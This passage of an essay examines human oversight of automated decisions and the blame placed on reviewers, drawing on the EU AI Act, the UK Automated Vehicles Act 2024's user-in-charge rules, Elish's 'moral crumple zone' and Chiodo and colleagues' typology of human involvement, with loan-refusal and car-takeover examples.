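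Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 requires someone who can correct the system. A bank could therefore have an employee sign every refusal and still have no effective oversight. European guidance requires the employee's involvement to be meaningful, and the credit-scoring case at the EU's Court of Justice shows that a nominal human decision may not be enough. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) interpret that case as one in which a person was supposed to make the final decision but in practice just accepted the score. They also note that human work at earlier stages, such as an engineer spending months setting careful limits on a lending program, does not seem to count towards satisfying Article 22.

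### The British answer for self-driving cars

Britain has taken a different approach with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving. Every authorised self-driving vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives, as the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. A person in position to control the car while it drives itself is a "user-in-charge". Under the section on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), that person commits no offence if the car runs a red light or hits someone.

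The immunity has a time limit. When the car can no longer drive itself, it issues a "transition demand", a request to take control within a set period.

| Situation | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | The company |
| The car has asked the person to take over, and the period is still running | The company |
| The person has taken control | The person, except for the results of something the car did earlier, provided the person then drove as a careful and competent driver would |
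| The period has ended and the person has not responded | The person is no longer immune, unless the offence results from the car breaking certain conditions of its authorisation |
| Nobody is in position to take control | The company, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey |

The user-in-charge is still the driver for other legal purposes. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the transport safety council PACTS, lists roadworthiness and maintenance among the remaining duties. The user-in-charge must also pay tolls, and loses the immunity by tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it should not.

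A driver who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not run out. Much of the evidence will be in the car's records. The law firm Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* says the Act backs its liability rules with strong duties to disclose information. A driver may need these duties because the company has an interest in showing that the period had ended.

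As of late 2026, these rules do not yet protect anyone on the road. A car needs authorisation before anyone can be its user-in-charge, and in June the government had yet to consult on how authorisation would work. That month it published draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposing that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft leaves the handover to other rules. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles*, and a pilot programme is under way. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to a summary of a minister's letter to Parliament (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026)).

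### The person who absorbs the blame

The British Act addresses a problem that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had named several years earlier. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and its owner. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where it is easy to dwell on the pilots' mistakes and forget the misleading stall warning. Blaming the operator is unfair and, as Chiodo and colleagues point out, can also allow a faulty system to stay in use.

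To tell whether an operator is a crumple zone in a given case, someone has to check what the operator knew and could do. Operators sometimes fail at a job they could have done, and a company that says so is not always looking for a scapegoat.

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies public policy on algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly cannot do what those policies expect of them. The requirement then makes flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that an official will check its output. Green would require the agency to show first that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works when tested. A speaker quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association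 IAPP, similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an online forum post, goes too far in saying there is no evidence that oversight works. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people improved on the AI's results in tasks where they were the better of the two. This finding is consistent with Green's argument, which requires only that an agency find out which kind of task it has before it relies on a reviewer. Article 14 partly meets that requirement. It demands that people can oversee a system "effectively", but it does not specify an experiment to prove that they can.

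### One signature or many questions

Chiodo and colleagues ask how a system's design affects who can be responsible for its output. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation, which can pause to query an outside source, in this case a person. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. This excludes a machine that requests an opinion but does not use it. The power to stop the machine does not count either, because stopping produces no output. They use route planning to illustrate three types of human involvement.

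| Type | Real questions | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the process | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks from several routes |
| Involved interaction | Two or more, with no fixed limit | The driver and the software work out the timing, roads and stops together |

Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight in a way that does not match the distinction between gates and switches. A clerk whose signature is necessary is a gate, but they call the clerk's role trivial monitoring if the clerk can only approve or reject. They give the same label to the Uber driver, which fits less well because a driver who grabs the wheel can steer somewhere the software would not have gone.

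Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, with a person answering the software's questions, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing. Twenty yes-or-no questions can also distinguish about a million options, and nobody could choose from a list that long. This process makes the reasoning clearer than a single sign-off does, but it makes responsibility harder to trace. When one person signs one output, everyone knows who approved it. After twenty questions, it may be impossible to tell whether a mistake came from the seventh answer or from how the software used it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

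They argue for the trade-off but don't prove it, and it is probably less rigid than they suggest. If the software always responds to the same answers in the same way, an investigator can change one answer, run the process again and see whether the result changes. This is harder when a different answer would have led to different questions later. A signature is also easy to overrate, because it identifies a person but doesn't show whether that person had any chance of spotting the error.

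Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos law for cases where no one can tell who caused the harm. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and no one could tell whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. An AI system has no obvious equivalent of years of exposure, and counting the questions each side answered would be arbitrary. Within months, Parliament reversed the ruling for this cancer and let victims claim the whole sum from any one of the employers. Parliament's rule may be the better model, since an injured person could claim from the company and leave it to settle with its suppliers who pays what share.

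### A loan and a takeover

A good reply to Elish and Green is that a named, accountable person gives anyone harmed by a decision a route to appeal, and has a reason to take care because they may have to explain what they did. Removing reviewers because they are often inaccurate could leave the public with nobody to ask about a decision.

Suppose software advises a bank to refuse a loan because it has attached a stranger's debt to the applicant's file, and an employee has a week to decide. If the file shows the wrong date of birth beside the debt, and the employee is free to approve the loan, they deserve some of the blame for missing the error. If they see only a score, or if managers question everyone who overrules one, they would be taking the blame for an error they had little power to prevent, even with a week to decide. The applicant still benefits from being able to appeal, because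 a second employee can correct the file and the bank can lend the money a few days late. That employee can be accountable for correcting the mistake without being to blame for it. Human review is therefore useful here, but the reviewer needs the file and real authority to change the decision.

The reply is much weaker for a ten-second takeover. Suppose a car on a motorway prompts its driver, who is watching a film, to take control because the lane ahead is closed. She takes the wheel after four seconds, fails to see a motorcyclist in the next lane and hits him. She has the authority to steer and probably the skill, but little time and almost no information about the traffic. An appeal cannot undo the motorcyclist's injuries. The threat of prosecution might usefully keep her awake and in her seat beforehand, but it cannot help her understand the road faster.

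Under the British Act, she stopped being the user-in-charge when she took control, so the law would treat her as an ordinary driver. If the car's earlier behaviour had contributed to the collision, she would keep her immunity only if she had driven as a careful and competent driver would "in the circumstances". A court could take those words to allow for someone who had looked up four seconds earlier, but no court has yet had to decide this. If she had kept her hands off the wheel, she would have stayed immune until the tenth second. The Act therefore gives drivers a legal reason to delay taking control, which may be useful if they check their mirrors in that time.

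A driver who does not respond loses the immunity when the period ends. By the earlier rough estimate, about 1% of older drivers who were reading would have made no input after ten seconds. A court would see each of them as one person who failed to respond, but the manufacturer could have predicted roughly how many there would be. The manufacturer also partly controls how early the car asks for help and how long it can keep driving safely without an answer, so making the company liable could lead to a better handover, while punishing the driver could not.
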